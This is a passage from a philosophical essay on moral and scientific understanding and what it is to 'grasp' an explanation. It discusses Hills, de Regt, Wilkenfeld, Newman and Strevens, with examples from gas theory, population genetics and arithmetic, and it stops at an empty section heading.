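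The manager could have every ability on Hills's list, because the list covers reasoning between an explanation and the thing explained, but not reasoning about what follows from the thing explained. Dishaw argues that people can understand why something has a property without fully understanding the property, against the objection that someone who misses the practical importance of wrongness cannot understand why anything is wrong. For example, Alice can understand that Zoe became an ophthalmologist for the pay and the chance to help people, even if Alice does not know that ophthalmologists are doctors. If Dishaw is right, the manager understands why raising the price is wrong but lacks a different kind of moral understanding. The case would then show that Hills's account leaves out part of moral understanding, but it would not be a counterexample to her account of understanding-why.

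Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that Hills's abilities are too narrow a basis for moral understanding, partly because they don't account for the importance of first-hand experience. For example, someone who has gone hungry may seem to have a better understanding of why it is right to give than someone who has only read about hunger. Hills could say that experience matters because it improves people's judgement, perhaps by making them notice needs that others miss. That reply is less convincing if the two people would judge every case alike and the one who went hungry still seems to understand better. Sliwa agrees with Hills that moral understanding is an ability, but thinks it is the ability to know right from wrong.

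### Whether more knowledge would be enough

Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* that no extra items of knowledge would guarantee understanding. The friend could tell the man who trusts him that it is right to stop for the stranger, and why, and that the same reason does not apply to the private school. The man could know all of this and still lack the good judgement that lets people form new true beliefs for themselves.

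The friend could give the man verdicts about particular cases, but these would leave other cases open. A general principle, such as that we owe help to anyone in serious need if we can give it without sacrificing much, would cover far more cases, but the man would have to apply it. He would have to decide whether a student who can't afford textbooks is in serious need, and whether missing a job interview is a large sacrifice. If the friend gave him a rule for recognising serious need, he would have to apply that rule too. Kant made the same point about judgement in general, that a rule for applying rules would itself require judgement. Eventually the man has to take a step that nobody has spelled out for him, much as Carroll's tortoise has to draw the conclusion and not just accept another premise.

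This is a good argument that having a stock of answers differs from being able to work out new ones, but it less clearly separates understanding from knowledge. If the man can recite the principle but can't apply it to a single case, it is doubtful that he knows it, because he hardly seems to have the concept of need. Knowing the principle properly may already take some of the judgement Hills has in mind. Sullivan and Khalifa both hold that the abilities involved in understanding are nothing special. To answer them, Hills needs an example of someone who clearly knows the principle but can't extend it to new cases. A student who solves every problem in the textbook, but can't solve the same problem when it is put in unfamiliar words, comes close. However, one could equally say that the student only partly knows the method.

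### Understanding-why as know-how

Hills describes cognitive control as "a set of abilities or know-how". On her view, understanding why it is right to give to charity is in some ways more like knowing how to swim than like knowing that Paris is the capital of France. This would distinguish understanding-why from propositional knowledge if know-how is not itself propositional knowledge.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. On their view, to know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride. You must also think of it under what they call a practical mode of presentation. They add this condition because someone who can't ride might watch a cyclist and know that this is a way to ride.

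If they are right, understanding-why could be a kind of propositional knowledge, but it would be knowledge of ways to reason rather than the explanatory knowledge that the trusting man has. An example is knowing that a certain way of weighing people's needs is a way to work out whom to help. The man could accept this too on his friend's authority, without thinking of it in the practical way. So knowing an explanation would still differ from understanding it, and the practical mode of presentation would have to account for the difference.

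Stanley and Williamson also deny that know-how requires ability. They say that a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play. Hills's phrase "abilities or know-how" does not separate the two, but the difference matters to what grasp is. The sleeping fire investigator, who still understands the fire, either keeps the know-how but loses the ability, or keeps a general ability that she temporarily cannot use. Hills could accept either description.

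Luck makes it harder for Hills to accept Stanley and Williamson's view that know-how is propositional knowledge. Sliwa's *Understanding and Knowing* quotes a case of Hills's in which a school receives very inaccurate textbooks and one lucky pupil gets the only accurate copy. Hills thinks the pupil can come to understand why something happened, but does not know why, because the pupil could so easily have learned something false. The pupil presumably gains the know-how that understanding requires. If that know-how is propositional knowledge and comes from the same lucky source, then this kind of luck does not always prevent propositional knowledge. Hills would have to give up either the assumption that it does or the view that know-how is propositional. Giving up the second seems easier for her, since many philosophers reject it on other grounds.

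A further objection to treating grasp as a skill is that people can normally choose whether to use a skill, as a pianist can decide not to play. But once someone notices how the need of the poor supports giving to charity, they can't decide not to notice it, even if they go on to reject the conclusion. Hills says that people can exercise their know-how if they choose, which seems wrong for the moment when a student suddenly gets a proof. However, some exercises of a skill are involuntary. People who can read can't look at a road sign in their own language and see only shapes, and reading is still a skill. An ability theorist can therefore accept that people don't always choose to grasp something.

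Grasp may also involve an awareness that a person can lack even if they have the relevant skills. A person could reliably infer p from q without realising that they are relying on q. Someone who grasps the explanation seems to be aware of believing p on the basis of q, even if they can't show that q is a good basis. Zagzebski goes further and holds that understanding is in some way transparent to the person who has it, though the illusion of explanatory depth suggests that people often misjudge what they understand. Hills's list of abilities partly accounts for this awareness, since people who can give q when asked why p have some access to their reasons. An opponent would say that they can answer because they already have the awareness. Testing this would require a person who gives the right reasons whenever asked but is not aware of them, and it is hard to be sure what such a person would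 be like.

### Passing on a grasp by testimony

If grasp is a set of abilities, that would explain why the boy does not get it from his parent. Telling him about the wiring does not enable him to explain other fires, just as telling someone how to juggle does not enable them to juggle. Hills wrote in 2009 that understanding why p "cannot" have the same relationship to testimony as knowing why p. She does not deny that people can teach understanding. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, distinguishes *transmission*, in which the learner takes the teacher's word and gets second-hand knowledge, from *propagation*, in which the learner gets first-hand knowledge. A parent who showed the boy how a loose connection heats up would be doing something closer to propagation.

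Boyd thinks that testimony can sometimes give people understanding directly. In his main example, there are two outs and a runner on third base, and a baseball pitcher deliberately throws four bad balls so that an excellent batter walks to first base and a fairly poor one bats next. A spectator who knows little about baseball can learn the reason from a companion and still not see how these facts explain the pitcher's choice. But a spectator who knows the game well, and had only missed how good the batter was, would understand as soon as someone mentioned it.

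Boyd describes this as fitting new information into a network of relations that the person already grasps. Almost anyone can easily understand how to play the video game Pong once told to move the paddle to hit the square, but other things are easy only for people with the right background. An experienced boxer may learn how to beat a left-handed opponent from the advice that it is like beating a right-hander, except that you counter the left hand instead of the right. A beginner given the same advice could still have a lot to work out.

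Grimm made a similar reply in 2020 with his example of the latecomer who says "traffic". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the speaker transmits understanding as directly as someone passes on the time of a train, as long as the listener has the right conceptual scaffolding. A defender of Hills can point out that the listener already had the relevant abilities and the speaker supplied only a fact. Boyd answers that knowledge works the same way. A listener needs concepts and background beliefs to learn anything from testimony, and nobody can form a belief on someone else's behalf, but we still say people get knowledge from what others tell them.

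This seems right, and it also affects the claim that abilities can't be passed on. The listener could explain why the speaker was late only after hearing about the traffic. So the listener gained a specific ability from testimony, the ability to supply this q for this p, by drawing on general abilities they already had. Testimony usually can't supply those general abilities all at once. This limit is enough to explain the boy's case, and it fits Hills's account better than the claim that understanding and testimony never go together.

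Someone might object that understanding has to be an achievement, and that the spectator and the boxer do too little for theirs to count as one. Pritchard holds that understanding involves either overcoming a significant obstacle or using significant ability. But on his view, a long putt by Tiger Woods is an achievement even though it is easy for Woods. Boyd argues that an expert who understands something at once is in the same position, because the expert did the hard work earlier. This argument does not cover Pong, which takes no special skill. Boyd sees no reason why simple things can't be understood, but his argument about experts does not depend on that claim.

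If testimony can give people understanding, Hills needs to say more about why relying on a friend's moral views seems odd. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd distinguishes deferential testimony, where the listener just takes the speaker's word, from cooperative testimony, which can give the listener moral understanding. On this view, the man who accepted his friend's claim about charity used the testimony in the wrong way, and he could have understood if they had talked through the reasons. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) considers several explanations of the oddity that don't involve grasp, including that there is no moral knowledge to pass on and that relying on others' moral views damages a person's character.

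## Intelligible theories and usable mental representations

Hills's six abilities concern an explanation that someone has already heard or found. Scientists often have to build the explanation first, from a theory that does not mention what they want to explain. In *EMU and inference*, Newman (2013) quotes Henk de Regt's example of a student who has memorised Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, and knows the relevant background conditions. The student still cannot use this knowledge to explain why jets fly. De Regt concludes that understanding requires skill in using a theory. He developed this view with Dennis Dieks in 2005, and at greater length in his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*.

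### Intelligible theories

In *From Explanation to Understanding*, de Regt (2019) restates the book's main criterion. There is scientific understanding of a phenomenon P if and only if some explanation of P:

- rests on an intelligible theory T,
- is empirically adequate, which roughly means that it fits what people observe, and
- is internally consistent.

*Intelligibility* is the value that scientists attach to the qualities of a theory that make it easier for them to use. Using a theory here means building models of particular phenomena with it. Because the theory does not fully determine the model, scientists have to decide what to leave out and what to approximate. De Regt thinks they can make these decisions well only if their skills match the qualities of the theory. Whether a theory is intelligible therefore depends on the scientist's training as well as on the theory itself.

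De Regt proposes an objective test of intelligibility, to answer the worry that it is a matter of taste. A theory T is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they "can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". The idea goes back to Werner Heisenberg, who wrote in 1927 that physicists understand a theory when they can see its qualitative consequences in all simple cases and have checked that applying it never leads to contradictions.

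### Heating a gas

De Regt's standard example is the kinetic theory of gases, which James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann developed in the nineteenth century. It treats a gas as a large number of particles that move according to Newton's laws. Suppose someone heats a gas in a sealed steel container that cannot expand. University of Calgary's *The Kinetic-Molecular Theory Explains the Behavior of Gases, Part I* reasons in much the same way as de Regt's physicists would:

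1. As the gas gets hotter, its molecules move faster on average.
2. Faster molecules hit the walls harder.
3. The container is no bigger than before, so faster molecules cross it in less time and hit the walls more often.
4. The pressure is the force of these impacts on each unit of area, so it rises.

No step in this reasoning involves a number. The same picture also shows why the pressure rises if the gas is squeezed into half the space at the same temperature. The molecules move no faster, but they have less distance to travel between walls, so they hit the walls more often.

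An exact calculation also gives the size of the effect. A molecule of mass m bounces back and forth at speed v between two walls a distance L apart. Each impact reverses its direction and gives the wall a momentum of 2mv. The molecule travels 2L between impacts on the same wall, so it hits that wall v/2L times a second. The average force is 2mv × v/2L = mv²/L. Speed appears twice in this product because a faster molecule hits the wall both harder and more often. The average of v² is proportional to the absolute temperature, so doubling that temperature makes the molecules about 1.41 times as fast and doubles the pressure.

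Someone who can follow only the four steps would get stuck if the container could expand. The heat would tend to raise the pressure and the extra space would tend to lower it, and the picture of flying molecules does not show which effect is larger. If the absolute temperature rises by 10% and the volume by 20%, the pressure falls by about 8%, but people have to calculate that. De Regt does not deny that calculation matters, but he claims that people who can see the simple consequences have a feel for how the theory works and can use it to build better models.

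Physicists modelled each molecule of a gas such as oxygen, whose molecules have two atoms, as a tiny dumbbell. Dumbbells can spin, so some of the heat makes them spin instead of making them travel faster. Someone with a feel for the theory can see from this, without calculating, that such a gas should need more heat than a gas of single atoms for the same rise in temperature.

### Pictures and other aids

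It helps that people can picture flying molecules. Lord Kelvin went further. De Regt's *Kelvin's dictum revived* quotes his view that the test of whether we understand a subject in physics is whether we can make a mechanical model of it. By this test, quantum theory was hard to understand, because nobody could build a satisfactory mechanical model of what it describes. Erwin Schrödinger complained that matrix mechanics, Heisenberg's version of the theory, gave physicists nothing to visualise, and he doubted that people could understand anything outside space and time.

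De Regt argues in *Space-time Visualisation and the Intelligibility of Physical Theories* that visualisation is an important tool for making a theory intelligible, but not a necessary one. Many physicists find visualisable theories easier to work with, and others get the same benefit from different qualities, such as simplicity or an appeal to causes. For example, a physicist used to thinking about symmetry can tell that if the laws of nature are the same everywhere, the total momentum of an isolated system stays constant. The physicist has little to picture, but recognises a characteristic consequence without an exact calculation.

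It is less clear that the test identifies what makes a theory intelligible. Lawler, in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, points out that de Regt offers it only as a sufficient condition. Scientists who fail the test might still find the theory intelligible, so failing it does not show that a theory is unintelligible. She also thinks that recognising a theory's consequences is a sign that someone can use it easily, not what makes them able to. Grimm's account similarly left open whether seeing a dependence consists in answering what-if questions, or whether answering them is only something people can do once they see it.

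Lawler also objects that de Regt's criterion requires an explanation to exist but does not mention anyone who has it. This objection matters more for individuals. De Regt is mostly concerned with what it takes for a scientific community to understand something. Fire scientists have an intelligible theory of how faulty wiring starts fires, so by this criterion there is scientific understanding of such fires, but Pritchard's boy still doesn't understand them. To apply the account to him, one has to ask whether *he* can use the theory, and he can't.

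Lawler also notes that the test commits de Regt to saying that people can gain understanding by citing a correlation. This is a problem, because the forecaster who relied on the barometer's needle would pass the test without grasping what storms depend on. De Regt accepts a similar result elsewhere. Most philosophers think the height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow and not the other way round, but according to Kareem Khalifa's review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, de Regt holds that shadows explain heights in some contexts. That may be true if someone chose the height to get a shadow of a certain length, but then the builder's intention seems to explain the height.

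### Changing a mental representation

People also understand many things without a theory of them, such as why a friend is in a bad mood. Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, offers an account meant to cover events, people and works of art as well as science. He starts from the idea that understanding something is related to being able to manipulate it. Because nobody can manipulate the Napoleonic Wars, and understanding is mental anyway, he concludes that people must be able to manipulate a mental representation.

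The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his definition of mental representations as "computational structures with content that are susceptible to mental transformations". That is, a mental representation is about something, and the mind can turn it into a different one. To understand a thing, a person must be able, in the situations that matter in the context, to change their representation of it into a slightly different one that supports useful inferences about the thing or useful ways of dealing with it. This includes being able to correct small mistakes and judge similar cases.

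Suppose the boy's parent believes the fault was in a kitchen socket, then learns it was in the wall behind the stairs. The parent can change that one detail and see why the fire cut off the upper floor so quickly. The parent can also imagine the same fault in an empty brick garage and expect much less damage. The boy has a representation too, since his belief about the wiring has content. But if someone tells him the fault was behind the stairs, he can only add this to what he was told before.

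Which inferences are useful depends on what people are trying to do, so Wilkenfeld lets context determine how much someone must be able to do to count as understanding. On Wilkenfeld's account, a student doing well in an introductory history class understands the period when the others in the room are fellow students, but not when they are a panel of experts.

J. Adam Carter objected in 2014 that the student among the experts has less understanding rather than none. This description is more natural, because the student has forgotten nothing and can still explain why one event led to another. Wilkenfeld could reply that "understands" works like "tall". A boy who is tall for his class is not tall among basketball players, although his height is the same. That reply explains why people might hesitate to say that the student understands, but it concedes most of Carter's point, because what the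 student can do with the representation doesn't change when the standard does. If grasp is something in the student's mind, it is more like the boy's height than his being tall, because it doesn't depend on the standard.

Wilkenfeld later proposed a different account, on which understanding depends on how compactly a person can store and use information.

### Newman's rules

Mark Newman describes in more detail how a mind could turn an explanation it has merely stored into one it can use. He models the mind as a large set of if-then rules. One of them might be "if air moves faster over a wing than under it, the pressure above the wing is lower", and another "if the pressure above the wing is lower, there is a net push upwards". Two rules are *coupled* when one sets off the other. Newman calls rules like these "ordinary rules" and says that "inference rules" couple them. His inferential model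 then distinguishes two states:

- *Knowing* an explanation is having active ordinary rules that correctly represent what it states.
- *Understanding* an explanation is having those ordinary rules coupled by the correct inference rules.

He illustrates the difference with three kinds of listener who hear the same explanation of why planes fly. His four-year-old daughter knows what all the words mean, can memorise the sentences, and believes them because she trusts him, but she has no answer when he asks how a hang-glider stays up. The students in his philosophy of science course have forgotten most of their physics, but they see that pressure is a force and that more force from below than from above will hold a plane up, and they recognise that the same principle works for hang-gliders. They can't say what would happen if the wing had twice the area, but a few students who know more physics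 can.

Newman mainly argues against Khalifa, who holds that explanatory knowledge and ordinary logical reasoning are enough for understanding. But he also thinks that de Regt and Grimm ask for too much when they require people to solve new problems, because he thinks the philosophy students understand why planes fly. It is hard, though, to separate following an explanation from solving new problems. The philosophy students have already applied the principle to hang-gliders, which were not in the explanation. In another of Newman's examples, a logic student sees why "not both A and B" is equivalent to "if A, then not B", but can't yet apply the rules involved to other problems. Newman thinks this student understands too. If he is right, someone can understand a derivation without being able to extend it at all. But if the hang-glider example better shows what understanding involves, then understanding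 already includes some of the ability to handle new cases that Hills requires.

According to Newman, people acquire inference rules by generalising from examples and adding exceptions when a generalisation fails. A rule gets stronger when its predictions succeed and weaker when they fail. This is a plausible account of how people learn, but people who learn this way may not learn what depends on what. The forecaster who relies on the needle would have a very strong rule after a thousand correct predictions. Newman requires the rules to be *correct*, but this excludes the forecaster only if a correct rule must do more than work so far.

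### Formulas and their meaning

*Chapter 6. Gases*, from a BCcampus chemistry textbook, answers the question about the heated container in two ways, first in terms of molecules and then by rearranging the ideal gas law to give P = nRT/V, where n is the amount of gas, R is a constant, T is the temperature and V is the volume. T is in the numerator, so if T goes up and everything else stays the same, P must go up too. Someone could reach this correct answer from the equation without knowing that P stands for pressure.

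A student might learn to use F = ma without knowing that the letters stand for force, mass and acceleration. Given any two of the values, the student always calculates the third correctly. But if someone asks whether a full shopping trolley or an empty one will pick up speed faster from the same push, the student doesn't know that the formula is relevant, while a shopper who has never studied algebra can answer immediately.

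The student's inferences are *formal*, because they depend only on how the symbols are arranged. The shopper's inference is *qualitative*, because it depends on what pushing and weight are, and on which way one thing changes when another does. Newman calls the formal kind "plug and chug" reasoning and denies that it is enough for understanding. Others, including Miloud Belkoniene, also stress the distinction.

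The student clearly makes reliable inferences without understanding, but this does not show that grasp is more than inferential ability. The student also can't infer "it will speed up more slowly" from "this trolley is heavier". The case shows only that the relevant inferences must include some about forces and trolleys as well as letters. If the student learned to make all of those as reliably as the shopper does, it would be much harder to deny that the student understood.

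Formal reasoning isn't always a sign of shallow understanding, either. The shopper can't say how much slower the full trolley will be, and would probably be wrong about a trolley in space, where a full load is weightless but still hard to get moving. Someone who knows what the letters mean and can calculate with them understands more than the shopper or someone who can only calculate.

### Models outside the head

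Much scientific reasoning is too long for anyone to do in their head. De Regt mentions scale models and computer models as aids to reasoning about how a mechanism works. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski make such aids central to their account of how models provide understanding. They hold that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can correctly infer what would happen if things were different, and that models are external tools for making these inferences. A scientist changes an assumption in the model, finds out what follows, and draws a conclusion about the real system. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski regard this as extended cognition, in which part of the thinking takes place outside the head, as in long division on paper.

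Wilkenfeld is stricter because he requires people to be able to perform the manipulations mentally. The two views differ on an engineer who can answer any question about a gas with a simulation, but almost none without it. Together, the engineer and the simulation can draw many inferences, but how much the engineer understands seems to depend on what else the engineer can do. One engineer might just type in a temperature and read out the pressure. Another might notice that the pressure is far too low for such a hot gas, and realise that someone has entered the wrong volume. Both give the same answers when the simulation works and the inputs are right, but only the second can tell when to trust the simulation.

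The first engineer still has something of value. In a note to *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) cites Johannes Lenhard's work on computer simulations in nanoscience, which are often too complex for anyone to follow. Lenhard argues that they can nonetheless let scientists control and intervene in phenomena, and calls this "pragmatic understanding". This is probably not understanding *why* the phenomena occur, since a scientist could have the control without an explanation. People can also retain some of what they learn from a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone might first discover how a system's parts are connected by handling it, and only later represent those connections in the mind.

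### False pictures that work

All of these accounts emphasise use, and people can sometimes use a false picture very well. De Regt's main example is the phlogiston theory, which Georg Stahl introduced in 1703. According to the theory, anything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston, which burning releases into the air. Chemists who accepted it thought that a candle in a closed vessel went out because the air could hold no more phlogiston. They could correctly infer that the candle would last longer in a bigger vessel, but the real reason is that a bigger vessel holds more oxygen.

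The theory also had the well-known problem that metals gained weight when they turned into a powder called calx, although they were supposed to lose phlogiston. Many chemists did not consider this fatal, since their chemistry was mostly qualitative and they saw weight as one property among others. De Regt concludes that the theory was probably intelligible to them and that there are reasons to think it gave them at least some understanding.

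So he deliberately accepts some false pictures. In the 2015 paper, he argues that the link between understanding and truth "can be severed", because understanding is a skill in using theories to predict how things behave. He still requires empirical adequacy, which excludes fantasies that conflict with observation. Khalifa doubts that this is enough. Just-so stories, which people make up to fit facts they already know, could be intelligible, consistent and empirically adequate, and it is hard to see why they would provide understanding.

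The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about Wilkenfeld's account, that it might count a consistent delusion as understanding. Wilkenfeld has a partial answer, which is that a delusion unrelated to real events will rarely support useful inferences about them. But the phlogiston theory did support useful inferences, so this answer does not cover every false picture. *Muddy understanding* (Wilkenfeld 2017) treats accuracy and intelligibility as two separate respects in which understanding can be good. *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* (Søndergaard 2023) drops the requirement of accuracy and holds that people understand something if they can manipulate a representation of the world to serve the interests that matter in the context. Newman's definitions would also allow a false picture, because someone's rules can correctly represent what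 an explanation states even if it is wrong, though he usually assumes that it is right.

A truth condition would exclude these cases by requiring that the central claims in the explanation or representation, the ones the person's inferences rely on, be true or nearly true. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti include a similar condition among five necessary conditions for understanding a phenomenon as well as possible, and list intelligibility separately.

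These philosophers could add the condition without changing their accounts of grasp. Joseph Priestley, who isolated oxygen in 1774 and called it "dephlogisticated air", could reason with the phlogiston theory as fluently as any chemist of his time. It seems reasonable to say that he firmly grasped the theory's explanation of why candles go out in closed vessels but did not understand why they go out, because the explanation was false.

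## Grasp as the ability to recognise instances

Strevens declined to analyse grasp in 2013, but in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024) he proposes that to grasp an explanation is to grasp its components and how they fit together. In science the components are mostly properties, such as having an electric charge, and to grasp a property is to be able to recognise its instances. Priestley had an ability of this kind, since he could reliably tell when he had dephlogisticated air even though his theory of it was false. Strevens tries to explain grasp with this one ability, whereas Hills lists six.

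### Two students who get the right answers

Strevens first imagines a biology student who has to work with *effective population size*. Chance alone makes some gene variants more common and others rarer from one generation to the next. Biologists call this genetic drift, and it is faster in small populations. A population's effective size is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would drift at the same rate. This can be far smaller than the actual number of animals. *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* (Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a horse breed of nearly 700 animals with an effective size of about two dozen, mainly because a few stallions were so popular.

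If Nm males and Nf females breed, the standard formula is Ne = 4NmNf/(Nm + Nf). With 10 males and 90 females, it gives 4 × 10 × 90 / 100 = 36, not 100, because half of the next generation's genes must come from the ten males. If we take one gene copy from each of two young animals, the chance that both copies came from fathers is 1/4, and the chance that it was the same father is then 1/10. For mothers, the chances are 1/4 and 1/90. So the chance that both copies came from a single parent is 1/40 + 1/360 = 1/36, the same as in an ideal population of 36.

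The student has learned by rote both formulas like this one and when to use each, and correctly answers 36. The student also knows the explanation the formula belongs to, having learned it from a competent teacher, but has no idea why the calculation should use any number other than 100.

This becomes clear when the scenario changes. According to *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* (Waples, 2024), the formula assumes that animals of the same sex differ only randomly in how many young they have. Suppose instead that one male fathers half the young and the other nine share the rest equally. The probability that two young share a father is then about 0.28, as if there were only 3.6 males, so the effective size falls to about 14. Someone who knows what the formula is for can work this out from the chance of a shared parent. The rote student either answers 36 again or has no formula to use.

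Strevens's other student is a beginner in Newtonian physics who has to explain why a block slides down a frictionless ramp. Gravity pulls the block straight down, but the net force must point along the ramp, so there must be another force, which is the ramp's push on the block at right angles to the surface. If the ramp slopes at 30°, this push is about 87% of the block's weight. It cancels the part of gravity that presses the block into the ramp, leaving a force of half the block's weight along the slope.

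Beginners find this push hard to accept because the ramp doesn't seem to be doing anything. *Connecting Three Pivotal Concepts in K-12 Science State Standards* (2016) cites research in which only half the students noted that a table pushes up on a book. The student in the example has learned to draw the correct arrow for a ramp, but leaves out or misplaces such forces in unfamiliar situations.

Real students do something similar. The University of Maryland's *ILD 3*, a guide for physics instructors, describes students who readily use this force to solve problems but set it equal to the object's full weight even where that is wrong. On the 30° ramp, this mistake would imply that the block rises off the surface. The guide suggests that such students may not have made sense of what the force is, and recommends showing them that even a desk compresses slightly, like a spring. Strevens would count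 the desk's compression as a further explanation. In his view, someone who can place these forces correctly in new situations already grasps them, even if, like Newton, they have no idea why solid objects are rigid.

Strevens thinks both students lack grasp because they can identify the property in only a few of the cases where it occurs. On this view, the physics student's trouble with ladders and bridges reduces their understanding of the ramp, even though every arrow on the ramp is correct. This is presumably because the explanation refers to a general kind of force, and the student doesn't really know what kind it is.

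### Accuracy and scope

Learning a definition would not necessarily help the biology student, who could memorise that too and still be unable to apply it. People also don't always need a definition to grasp an explanation. Entomologists grasp explanations about insects without a settled theory of what makes something an insect, and dog owners can recognise dogs and understand why they have such a good sense of smell without any theory of what a dog is.

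Strevens uses "recognition" broadly, to mean "simply inference to a conclusion of the form, 'This is one of those'", so the ability he has in mind is already inferential. In this sense, people can recognise that 41 is a prime number, or that there is a black hole at the centre of the galaxy.

Grasp varies in two ways. *Accuracy* is how reliably someone distinguishes instances from everything else, and *scope* is the range of instances they can recognise. A person who never mistakes a fox for a dog but does not realise that a chihuahua is a dog has good accuracy and limited scope. Speed makes no difference in itself, so practising long division does not improve anyone's grasp of division. Merely possible instances also count, such as invented breeds of dog. Mergeay and colleagues say that even conservation geneticists get confused about effective population size, because several different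 quantities go by that name.

Recognition can also be indirect. Most people recognise dogs by how they look and behave, although what makes an animal a dog may be its ancestry. Even an imperfect sign adds a little to a person's grasp of what something is. Knowing that flamingos are typically pink helps, for example, although the colour comes from their diet and young or captive ones are often white.

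A person needs only one method of recognising a given instance, and it need not be practical. Visitors to a gallery may be unable to pick out the forgeries, but Strevens thinks they grasp what a forgery is, because they would recognise one if they watched the forger make it.

This standard is easy to meet. Pritchard's boy would notice if a cable glowed and set fire to the curtains, so perhaps he grasps what faulty wiring is after all. Strevens could reply that the boy would recognise a fire but not a fault, since he couldn't say how the cable differs from the wires in an electric heater, which are supposed to glow. That seems right, but it means the boy's grasp depends less on what he could see than on what he could conclude from it.

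### Instruments and other people

Identifying fossils as trilobites only by reading a museum's labels does not amount to grasping what a trilobite is. Strevens therefore requires that people be able to recognise instances without help from others. His main example is the "scanners" whom physicists hired after the Second World War to inspect photographs of particle interactions. A good scanner could reliably spot proton tracks with hardly any idea what a proton was. But the scanners did not know how to produce such photographs, so they depended on the physicists each time. People may learn from a teacher, provided they can then recognise instances alone. Dog owners, for example, learned from others what dogs look like but no longer need anyone to point one out.

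Strevens allows people to use instruments to recognise instances if they could work out how to use them. Someone who knows no optics can test a microscope by pointing it at small things whose structure they already know. He treats eyes the same way, as detectors that people happen to be born knowing how to use. So a fire investigator keeps her grasp while asleep, and would keep it even if she lost her sight.

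People can be able to recognise something even if they lack the means to observe it. Most people grasp planets around other stars better than they grasp dark energy, although detecting either takes elaborate equipment. Strevens explains this by saying that they would recognise such a planet from a nearby spacecraft, though nobody could live long enough to get there, whereas no journey would help them recognise dark energy.

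It is not always clear whether something is an instrument or another agent. In *Grasping a proposition*, Hu mentions asking ChatGPT whether a large number is prime, and suggests that Strevens would count this towards a person's grasp only if they understood something about how ChatGPT works. It is also unclear whether a language model trained on human text could recognise anything unaided.

### Detecting a property and using it

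Hills requires people to reason both to an explanation and from it. Strevens thinks grasp is *one-sided*, because it depends on detecting a property and not on using that information. This would make grasp less than inferential ability, which covers reasoning in both directions. It would also be easier to say that the person who learned from Lipton's orrery has grasped something, because people can recognise things they can't put into words.

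Strevens accepts that in science the ability to recognise instances of a property usually goes together with the ability to use that property to predict and explain. A physicist may recognise that a glass rod is charged by relying on the knowledge that someone rubbed it with silk, or that it gives off sparks. The same beliefs about charge also let the physicist predict and explain things.

Strevens separates the two sides with the example of a child who is good at arithmetic and has just learned that a prime number has no divisors other than 1 and itself. The child can work out that 41 is prime and that 91 is not, because it is 7 × 13. But the child may not know that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and would not know how to use this fact to prove anything. He thinks the child firmly grasps what it is to be prime, despite having almost no ability to use the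 property in mathematics.

The child does seem to grasp the property of being prime. But the definition that lets the child detect primes also lets the child draw simple conclusions, for instance that a class of 31 pupils will not divide into equal teams of several pupils each, because 31 is prime. So the example shows that grasping a property requires very little ability to use it, but not that it requires none. Hills could accept the example anyway, since her list concerns grasping a reason why something is so, and a child who grasps a property may still fail to grasp explanations that involve it.

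Strevens himself supplies a better test, someone who can detect a property but conclude nothing from it. Suppose mathematicians define a "thrime" as a prime between 15 and 30. Someone learns only that the word refers to a mathematical property and that 17, 19, 23 and 29 are the numbers that have it. This person will identify every thrime correctly, but has little or no grasp of what a thrime is. The same four numbers are also the odd numbers between 15 and 30 that are not divisible by 3 or 5, so the list doesn't show which property the word refers to.

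Strevens's final version of the account deals with this by saying that people grasp a property to the extent that whatever enables them to *think about* it also enables them to *recognise* it. The word "thrime" lets the person think about the property, but only the list lets them recognise it. The definition of a prime lets the child do both, and familiarity with dogs does the same for a dog owner. The revised account would probably also imply that a biology student who had somehow memorised a formula for every possible population lacks grasp.

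The person with the list infers "this is a thrime" with perfect reliability, so on the final version reliable recognition is not enough for grasp. An inferential theorist has a simpler diagnosis: the person can't infer anything else, such as that 23 has no divisors other than 1 and itself *because* it is a thrime. This diagnosis also fits the scanners, who could spot protons but knew little of what followed from finding one. Strevens cannot adopt it without giving up one-sidedness.

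### Hu's objections

Hu argues that people can have some grasp of a proposition without being able to recognise instances of every property it mentions. He describes a man who mistakes every fox for a dog, but who has heard that foxes usually live two to four years and dogs ten to thirteen, and knows that an animal with wings is not a fox. It seems too strict to say that this man has no grasp of the claim that dogs and foxes are different animals. Strevens might reply that the man has a little accuracy because he can distinguish foxes from some other things. But Strevens would then have to credit people with some grasp of a property even when they can't identify a single instance of it.

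Hu's main example is the proposition that 95,369 is a prime number greater than 10,000. He imagines someone who knows the definition of a prime but can't tell, without help, whether any particular number above 10,000 is one. This person can still answer questions about the proposition. They can say that adding 831 to the number would give 96,200, which is not prime, and that if the proposition is true, numbers ending in 9 are not always divisible by 3. Because Hu ties grasp to counterfactual reasoning, he concludes that this person has some grasp of the proposition, and that Strevens must deny that they do.

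But Strevens probably doesn't need to deny it. Anyone who can do long division can divide 95,369 by each of the 63 primes up to 307 and find that every division leaves a remainder. They can stop there because the product of any two larger primes is greater than 95,369. Recognition only has to be possible in principle, and speed doesn't matter, so this person can recognise large primes just as the child can recognise small ones.

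More generally, Hu distinguishes grasping a proposition from grasping a fact. He finds it plausible that people grasp the fact that something is so only if they recognise what makes it true. But they can grasp a proposition while still undecided about it, as when a fire investigator considers faulty wiring, lightning and a cigarette before examining the debris. The distinction matters less for understanding-why, which requires a correct explanation and therefore a grasp of the facts. Strevens also suggests covering false theories by asking what people could recognise if the theory were true. By that test, Priestley grasped phlogiston if he could have identified it in a world that contained some.

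### Causes and whole explanations

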